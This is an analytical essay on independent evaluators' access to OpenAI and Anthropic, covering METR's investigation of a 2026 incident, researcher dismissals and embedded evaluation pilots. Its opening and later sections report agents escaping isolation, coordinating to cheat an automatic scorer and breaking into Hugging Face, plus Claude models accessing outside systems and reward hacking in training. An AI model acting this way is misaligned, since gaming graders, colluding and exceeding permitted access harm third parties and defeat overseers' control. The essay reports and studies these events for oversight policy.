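In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into a target program through one particular flaw. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

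On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation the next day. The two organisations had probably been talking already, so the proposal may not have led to the access. The incident probably mattered more. It put OpenAI under the kind of suspicion that Holly Elmore had expected would make companies welcome evaluators, although the suspicion came from the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents and not from a campaign.

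Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, visited OpenAI's premises, planning to stay two days. When their drafts pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI responded by inviting them back twice, for six days in total, and the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

But OpenAI kept the scope narrow. It chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the agents' earlier use of unsanctioned message boards during training, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI added one of the seven itself, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR answered that impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat, which puts part of the blame on the test.

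OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, which it had not done for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what the company still had not disclosed, so bringing in METR evidently did not satisfy the press.

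### Anthropic's incidents and its speed of research

In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

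These terms are much broader than OpenAI's six days and fixed dates, though OpenAI gave access while its own inquiry was still under way. The investigation proved useful before METR reported anything. Anthropic had disclosed only three incidents in July. While assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed that its earlier search had missed some, and it then found the fourth incident. METR had not published its findings by 5 November.

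METR's separate reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models are a better test of whether criticism reduces access. In October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of one such report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified. A review the following May was much harsher. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion about the danger that AI could automate AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

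Three months later, Anthropic let METR study the same subject from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

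In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this risk, which is an awkward finding for a company to have an outsider publish.

Anthropic could not easily suppress METR's conclusions, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up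 the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. This is still a large improvement on 2023, when the evaluation team had no right to disclose anything.

### METR's rules for working with companies

METR takes no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies. Its income comes from other donors and, in small part, from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation alone.

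Free use of models is still a benefit that a company could withdraw. METR could probably replace the $400,000, which is less than 1% of the about $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. Other benefits, such as a higher processing limit, would be harder to buy. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute, which let them search a very large set of transcripts in a few days.

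METR protects company secrets with a six-level confidentiality policy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The policy covers METR's relationships with companies as well as technical information (METR, 2026).

METR's rules on editorial independence are more of a compromise. In its recent projects, companies could remove confidential facts, but METR reserved the right to reveal important redactions. METR wants future assessments to set clearer standards for what companies must tell the assessor and the public.

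METR has also described how its need for access affects what it writes. While preparing the Frontier Risk Report, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributed choices like these partly to its need for good working relationships. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

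This is the best evidence so far for Elmore's claim that dependence on companies shapes what researchers publish. The effect METR admits to is modest, because a careful evaluator might leave out a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. Avoiding comparisons harms the public more, because a comparison would help a government decide which company to inspect first, and campaigners could use it to press the worst performer.

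A reader commented under the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true when only a few people cared about METR's work, but it is less clear now. *The situation we are in*, by haggstrom, quotes a statement from METR's side that the organisation was struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments requested. An evaluator with more requests than it can handle can more easily refuse bad terms, although it still can't study a company's secret models without that company's consent.

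### What METR has said about slowing AI

METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI's capabilities and risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. It warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that decision-makers might fail to coordinate in time. METR takes no position in this description on whether companies should slow down.

Some of its staff have spoken more bluntly. The statement haggstrom quotes calls the present situation "chaotic and rushed" and says that AI companies "aren't on top of the basics". In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot, possibly the last one. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate in September about the same incident and similar risks across the industry. As far as the published record shows,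 none of these statements amounts to a call for a pause.

METR has acknowledged restraint in how it criticises companies, but it has not said that it stays silent on a slowdown because it fears losing access. It may have other reasons. Supporting a pause would make it harder for an evaluator to convince the pause's opponents that its measurements were impartial, and METR's staff may disagree about whether to support one.

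METR's reports help slowdown advocates anyway. secureainow used the Frontier Risk Report in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed alongside calls for a slowdown. The companies must have expected such uses, but they still gave METR the information.

### Why criticism did not cost METR its access

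These events are encouraging for critics. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access after a harsh review, and OpenAI kept working with METR after the Hugging Face report. In October METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks inside OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood, and in November METR joined the company's pilot of embedded assessments. This work went ahead despite a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom said contact with METR was an issue. The parties may have agreed to some of this work before the critical findings appeared, but OpenAI did not visibly cancel any of it.

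METR's criticism is easier for a company to tolerate than a campaigner's, though. Its May review criticised the reasoning in a document, which Anthropic could improve in the next edition. Improvements such as a better survey would not satisfy a slowdown advocate. In November METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. It also thanked the companies, sometimes warmly, in the same reports that criticised them.

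A company may even want an evaluator that publishes bad news, because otherwise people wouldn't believe the good news. OpenAI needed someone credible to examine the Hugging Face attack, and a firm that always approved of OpenAI would not have been credible. A favourable finding from MIRI might convince the public even more, but OpenAI would have little reason to expect one. Companies may invite METR partly because it is independent and partly because it is neutral on a pause, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen to an evaluator that joined the campaign.

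Anthropic also had less reason than most companies to resent the November assessment. Its chief executive had called for slower development in September, and evidence that AI was speeding up AI research supported that position. The company accepted an uncomfortable conclusion, but the redactions show that it would not publish details that might help its competitors.

METR's history is more informative about spillover. The Frontier Risk Report and the long stays at Anthropic and OpenAI all date from 2026, when protests were frequent and someone attacked Sam Altman's home. If companies were punishing evaluators for what campaigners did, METR was a large exception. However, METR, like Apollo Research, is better known than most outside researchers.

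METR could also have lost opportunities that outsiders don't know about. Companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report silently, and METR's confidentiality policy covers its dealings with them. If a company had withdrawn an invitation because of something METR published, METR might not have been free to say so.

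## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR relied on Tomek Korbak, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, to answer technical questions for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On 1 October 2026, five weeks after METR published its report, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. All three deny wrongdoing, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job.

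### From the first reports to the letter

Two of the three had been outside evaluators. Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. At OpenAI, Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

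OpenAI had promised outsiders more access shortly before the dismissals. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after the signing, according to Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and strongly criticised the decision.

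In its first statement, to the news agency AFP, the company said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify what the information was or how the researchers had mishandled it. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of it had allegedly gone to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

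On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals and the company's later statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

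OpenAI replied on X the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

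Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported a more specific allegation, that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The researchers deny wrongdoing.

### Two accounts of the reasons

Each of the three researchers described a different conversation with OpenAI. The table lists the reasons they say the company gave them, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and their replies.

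| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, in the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, he consulted his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
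| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not said publicly which rules each of them broke, what information was involved, who received it or whether the disclosure did any harm. Korbak says the company gave him the reason for his dismissal only orally. The letter also mentions a rumour that one of them had shared a board-level memo. The three say nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them. They also deny being the source for The Information's 1 September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

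The two accounts may partly describe the same messages. OpenAI could regard a message to METR as a breach of its information rules, while Korbak regarded it as an ordinary part of the investigation. Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details, but a security team might object to him deciding which details were sensitive.

The accounts do conflict on whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were, whereas the letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and the policies as "being developed in real time". An independent reviewer could settle this by comparing the messages with the written policies in force on the day. OpenAI has not announced such a review.

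The reason Wang reports for her dismissal concerns a colleague's email, so her case fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI was punishing contact with evaluators. If her account is complete, the offence sounds minor. But OpenAI alleges several violations, so she may have omitted some or be unaware of them.

The company also had reasons unrelated to METR to worry about leaks. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Managers who have just dealt with suspected spying may have little patience for informal sharing, even by people they believe meant well.

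OpenAI had dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman. In that case too, outsiders could not tell how much the dismissals were due to the alleged leaks and how much to the power struggle.

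The public evidence is therefore not enough to show that OpenAI dismissed the three for talking to evaluators. But at least two of them believed it did, and their former colleagues may have concluded the same.

### Why evaluators need employees who will talk to them

An agreement between a company and an evaluator may list the models and records the evaluator can see, but its drafters can't anticipate every question. Someone has to explain what a label in a log means, or mention that a second log exists. METR got more transcripts of the Hugging Face attack by pointing out gaps, but evaluators can't ask for records they don't know exist. Employees often know which records are missing.

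Employees' help matters most when the formal terms are narrow, as they were in that investigation. According to a September letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and the attack seemed broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Outsiders can find some things without employees' help, but only if the agents leave traces where outsiders can look.

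Most employees gain little from helping an evaluator, so even a small risk may deter them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee thinks answering an informal question does $1,000 worth of good, and that dismissal would cost them $2 million in pay and equity. They should then answer only if the chance of dismissal is below 1 in 2,000. Someone who had never considered the danger could easily estimate a higher chance after reading that a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building.

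Few of OpenAI's roughly 10,000 employees deal with outside evaluators, and those who do will compare themselves with Korbak and Balesni. The dismissals could therefore influence them, even though three people are a tiny share of the workforce.

Unclear rules make this worse, because employees who don't know what is allowed will avoid some conversations that the company would have permitted. They can also protect themselves by sending every question to the legal department, which may be reasonable when the question is about an unreleased model's design. But an answer that took a week to clear could have come too late for METR's short visits to OpenAI.

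Of the letter's recommendations, the request for written rules is therefore probably the most useful to outside researchers. Even strict rules would help if they made clear which questions employees could answer immediately. They would also make a later dismissal easier to judge, since the company would have to identify the rule the employee had broken.

Losing a contact hampers an evaluator even if the company appoints a replacement immediately, because the new person has to learn what the evaluator already knows and both have to work out how far they can trust each other. Korbak and colleagues write that close communication was essential to building trust during the investigation. Former evaluators such as Balesni are especially useful contacts because they know what an evaluator needs, though the same background may lead a suspicious manager to doubt their loyalty. A company can therefore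 unintentionally make an evaluator's work harder, even if it doesn't cancel an agreement.

### Contact after the dismissals

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work. METR joined the pilot of embedded assessments the following month, which suggests that OpenAI was not trying to get rid of METR.

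Koch saw a contradiction between OpenAI's promise to share information with evaluators and its dismissal of people for allegedly doing so. The two are compatible if the company wants evaluators to receive only information it has approved. That would help evaluators with a formal agreement but hurt those without one who rely on employees being willing to answer an email, such as a university researcher with a question about one of OpenAI's published results.

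It is much harder to find out whether informal contact shrank after October. The claim that employees became afraid comes mainly from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who know their former colleagues well but have an interest in showing that the decision did damage. Forlini describes continuing debate inside the company, so at least some employees were still willing to argue about the decision.

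Future evaluations could provide better evidence, because METR has disclosed how many people it spoke to in its recent projects. If later assessments of OpenAI involve fewer conversations, or if lawyers start to attend them, that would suggest employees have become more cautious. The dismissals might not be the cause, though, because a company worried about spying might restrict conversations anyway.

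### Did support for a slowdown play a part?

All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they lost their jobs. Tech Times UK collected some of their posts. On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang, responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of "speeding towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

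Wang's post comes closest to supporting a slowdown, though she makes no demand in it. The letter also credits her with coining the term "pacing", which the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter made popular in July. It says 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", but Korbak and colleagues do not say whether they signed it themselves.

Support for slower development is an unlikely reason for the dismissals. Altman had joined the call for a slowdown less than three weeks earlier (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). If OpenAI had wanted to punish people for supporting one, it would also have had hundreds of other signatories to choose from. Tech Times UK found no reporting that connected the three researchers' public comments with their dismissal.

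Balesni's work on monitorability is harder to separate from slowdown advocacy. A model is monitorable if people can follow its reasoning well enough to notice when it plans something harmful. Some new designs may make models more capable but their reasoning harder to read. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. The letter goes further and argues that, as long as safety depends on monitoring, companies should not pursue developments that make models harder to monitor. Such a rule would close off some routes to stronger models and could slow any company that accepted it.

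This work may have conflicted with OpenAI's commercial interests. Koch points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preventing "a race into unmonitorability", although the company's documentation described Astra as harder to monitor. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The Astra release makes that motive more plausible but is not evidence that OpenAI acted on it. Pachocki publicly shared Balesni's goal, and Balesni says senior people at OpenAI supported the project.

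Even if Balesni is right, his case differs from what people feared in the 2023 debate. They expected campaigners to anger the companies and quiet cooperation to be the safe choice. Balesni and Korbak had cooperated quietly with METR and other companies, and they lost their jobs. Hundreds of their colleagues signed a public letter about controlling the pace of AI, apparently without any penalty. One likely reason is that giving an evaluator useful help often requires discussing confidential matters, while a public letter need not reveal any company secrets. Helping outsiders in private can therefore be riskier for an employee than joining a public appeal. An outside researcher whose contact is dismissed loses that person's help whether or not the researcher has ever campaigned.

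## OpenAI's embedded evaluators: what was promised and what was granted

On 16 November 2026, about six weeks after dismissing the three researchers, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. This was part of what the three researchers had asked for. The agreements gave outsiders more than OpenAI had offered a year earlier, but less than Sam Altman had promised in September.

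### From the September pledges to the November agreements

Anthropic was the first to pledge, in September 2026, to host independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Altman's pledge of 12 September as a response to Anthropic's.

Both pledges belonged to a proposal for slower AI development. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of frontier companies called that month for pacing frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Evaluators would help with pacing because a company can't easily convince its rivals that it has slowed down unless an outsider can check.

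Days later, on 21 September, the AI policy research organisation GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. GovAI advised companies to start hosting evaluators immediately, let them work continuously, have them publish detailed reports at least every quarter and give them a clear way to escalate problems.

OpenAI published its own plan the next day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four areas for outside assessment. For one of these, safety cases, OpenAI wanted outsiders to check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the stated conditions and whether its training methods rewarded deception. It expected several assessors to divide this work by expertise. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

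The plan for specialised assignments was already narrower than what Altman had promised. Employees have particular jobs too, but they can usually read or ask about a colleague's project. The plan came out before the three researchers lost their jobs, so their dismissal can't be why OpenAI preferred specialised assignments.

Later in September OpenAI signed the White House Accord, the voluntary commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In November the company presented its new agreements as a way of meeting the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. Hosting evaluators with limited access plausibly satisfies the Accord, but not Altman's pledge of "employee-like access".

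### What each evaluator received

OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The four assignments differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Subject | Time and staff | What OpenAI opened |
|---|---|---|---|
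| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |
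| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A first phase on this run, with a separate assessment of monitoring planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers on site, publishing findings as they go | Model internals |

Apollo's assignment shows why evaluators want to see training and not just the finished model. OpenAI asked it to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Earlier work by the two organisations had found that during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, the model can increasingly favour satisfying its grader over doing what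 the user asked. A tester who sees only the final model can't observe this trend or find out which part of the training produced it.

METR chooses its own priorities and experiments, but only for one training run and within agreed limits on access and resources. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for another assessment of the company's monitors, which the two organizations recently stress-tested together.

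Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessment written mainly for the company is still less useful to the public than one written for outsiders.

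The published financial terms are clearest for Transluce, which takes no payment but lets OpenAI cover its computing costs. METR's standing policy also rules out payment from AI companies. OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and computing power. All four evaluators can publish findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

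These terms improve on those of November 2025. By default, OpenAI then gave assessors only models that it intended to release or considered ready for production, and its contracts required written approval before any publication. A year later, it was giving assessors access to checkpoints and unreleased models, and Apollo and Transluce had won explicit rights to tell readers about the limits on their work.

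The pilots fall short of GovAI's recommendations, mainly because they are temporary. GovAI also wanted evaluators to cover three areas from the start: model alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents. The four pilots cover alignment and monitoring, but none is mainly about permissions, which is odd so soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

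### Transluce's terms in detail

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, sets out its conditions in unusual detail.

Its staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). They can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, read raw chains of thought and run some of their own tests. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and testing, so they may find misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed.

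Six weeks is 30 working days, minus any the team takes off for Christmas and New Year. That is still more than a typical tester gets, but Transluce also has to learn how an unfamiliar company does its testing.

Transluce can ask OpenAI for anything it needs and doesn't have, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Refusals usually leave no public record, but later evaluators and legislators will be able to see what OpenAI refused Transluce.

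OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are ordinary concerns, but "conflict of interest" is broad enough that a company could apply it to someone who had marched outside its offices. There is no report that OpenAI has done so. If it did, the public might not find out, because Transluce's promise to disclose refusals covers requests for access but not rejected staff.

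Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The second restriction is more serious. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face test were copies of an internal-only model. These terms would bar Transluce from publishing a finding of similar behaviour in such a model, even if the finding revealed no trade secret. METR's investigation of that attack was also narrowly limited, but METR did tell the public what the internal model had done.

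The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. It can also approach the committee directly. But Transluce's published terms don't oblige the committee to act on a warning or tell the public about it.

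Transluce calls the pilot a first step and says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### How far this falls short of employee-level access

Critics objected most to the limits on contact with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help an assessor find blind spots, which was also the main reason Korbak's help had been so useful to METR.

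Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to additional people.

This rule gives employees some of the clarity that the three dismissed researchers wanted. An engineer on the approved list can answer Apollo's questions with much less fear of ending up like Korbak. Anyone not on the list would have to ask OpenAI for permission, which would probably reveal who wanted to talk. An employee with a serious concern about a manager would therefore have good reason to keep quiet, even though evaluators most need to hear from such employees.

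Apollo can publish information from a discussion with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it, subject to redaction. If it had no access to the records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

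Such a rule is defensible because employees misremember things and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour among its staff. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, though it can redact the evidence behind such a finding. The problem is that the company decides whether to confirm a story that may embarrass it.

Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to retreat from it quietly. Mowshowitz was more pleased. He welcomed the choice of credible evaluators when nobody was forcing OpenAI to host them, but he also thought the agreements did not fulfil the pledge.

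OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns, so the industry can develop good practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The point about standards is partly right. The industry had not agreed on what an embedded evaluator should be able to see, although GovAI and Apollo had published proposals in September and Transluce will document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The lack of agreement is a reasonable excuse for starting small, but a weaker defence against the charge of breaking a promise, because Altman himself had set the standard as the access employees have, and OpenAI knows what that is.

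The promise to deepen access is easier to test. If Transluce returns in early 2027 and can interview staff freely, read internal discussions or publish results about internal models, OpenAI will look sincere in having called these pilots a beginning. A second six-week visit on the same terms would support Korbak's view.

### The December dispute with Apollo Research

Apollo Research had been pressing for deeper access before OpenAI let it in. On 29 September, Apollo published its essay on embedded evaluators, which called for "employee-equivalent access". Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI.

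OpenAI announced Apollo's placement seven weeks after that essay, so publicly calling existing access inadequate did not disqualify Apollo. But Apollo's request was fairly safe, because Altman had already promised what it was asking for. The essay may also not have influenced OpenAI's decision, since according to the essay, Apollo had already spent a couple of months taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

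Problems with the arrangement emerged within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI now understood the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definitive result.

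OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, Faisal (2026) reported on 5 December in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The two sides had not publicly resolved the disagreement by the end of that day.

If Meinke is right, OpenAI granted much less access than the November announcement described. Apollo Research had said it would study training, evaluations and internal deployment. Examining part of one training run can't show whether models attempt subversion during internal use. OpenAI had also promised access to "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural.

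The two accounts might be compatible if they refer to different periods. OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages, and its list of models and records covered only the first. Apollo planned two reports, one on training incentives and one on everything else. OpenAI may regard a narrow look at training as the first stage, while Apollo may have learned that little will follow it. But Meinke referred to the full scope of the assessment, which makes a misunderstanding about stages less likely. Reading the written agreement could probably resolve much of this, unless it left OpenAI to interpret the word "selected".

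Apollo criticised OpenAI in public while its placement was at stake. It had earlier said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but accepted them anyway. The agreement protects its right to explain the limits on its work, a right EconoTimes mentions alongside the complaint. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies softened some of its reports, but Apollo's criticism suggests that not every evaluator with access becomes timid.

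If OpenAI widens the scope after Apollo's complaint, that would be a small but well-documented success for public pressure. If it ends the placement early or does not invite Apollo back, that could be retaliation, although OpenAI might also say that the pilot had run its course. Neither outcome would be caused by slowdown advocacy, because Apollo was complaining about the terms of an evaluation, not asking OpenAI to stop building models.

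### Why the companies made the pledges

The Hugging Face attack was probably the most important cause of the pledges. OpenAI's agents carried it out in July, METR published its findings in late August, and the companies made their pledges in September. NPR describes Altman's promise as coming after the attack had shaken the field and drawn public attention to the dangers. The attack also explains why the companies offered evaluators a place inside, since the agents misbehaved during development, when ordinary outside testers would not have been there.

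Access had been getting deeper before July, though, and the attack sped that up. Four companies had let METR examine their best internal models in February and March.

Rivalry explains Altman's pledge better than it explains Anthropic's, because Anthropic had already promised employee-level access and OpenAI would have looked secretive if it had promised less. Rivalry may also help explain the gap between the promise and the agreements. A company can match a competitor's announcement with one social media post, but it needs months of work by lawyers and security staff to let outsiders read internal messages.

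The companies also had reason to expect regulation. The week after his pledge, Altman argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, according to Constantin. A company that expects such a law has good reason to run its own version first, because lawmakers may copy a working arrangement that the company helped design. OpenAI cited the White House Accord in November, which fits this explanation. If the company was responding to official expectations, it would have reason to do roughly what the Accord asked and little more.

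The evidence for public campaigning is harder to interpret. Protesters had been demonstrating outside AI companies since 2023, but for more than three years no company promised outsiders employee-level access. Then two companies did so within two months of the attack. If campaigning alone had been enough, the promises should have come sooner. It could still have mattered by preparing the public to see the attack as part of a larger danger. Campaigning had also grown a great deal by July 2026, the month of the attack, when hundreds of people marched past three companies' offices.

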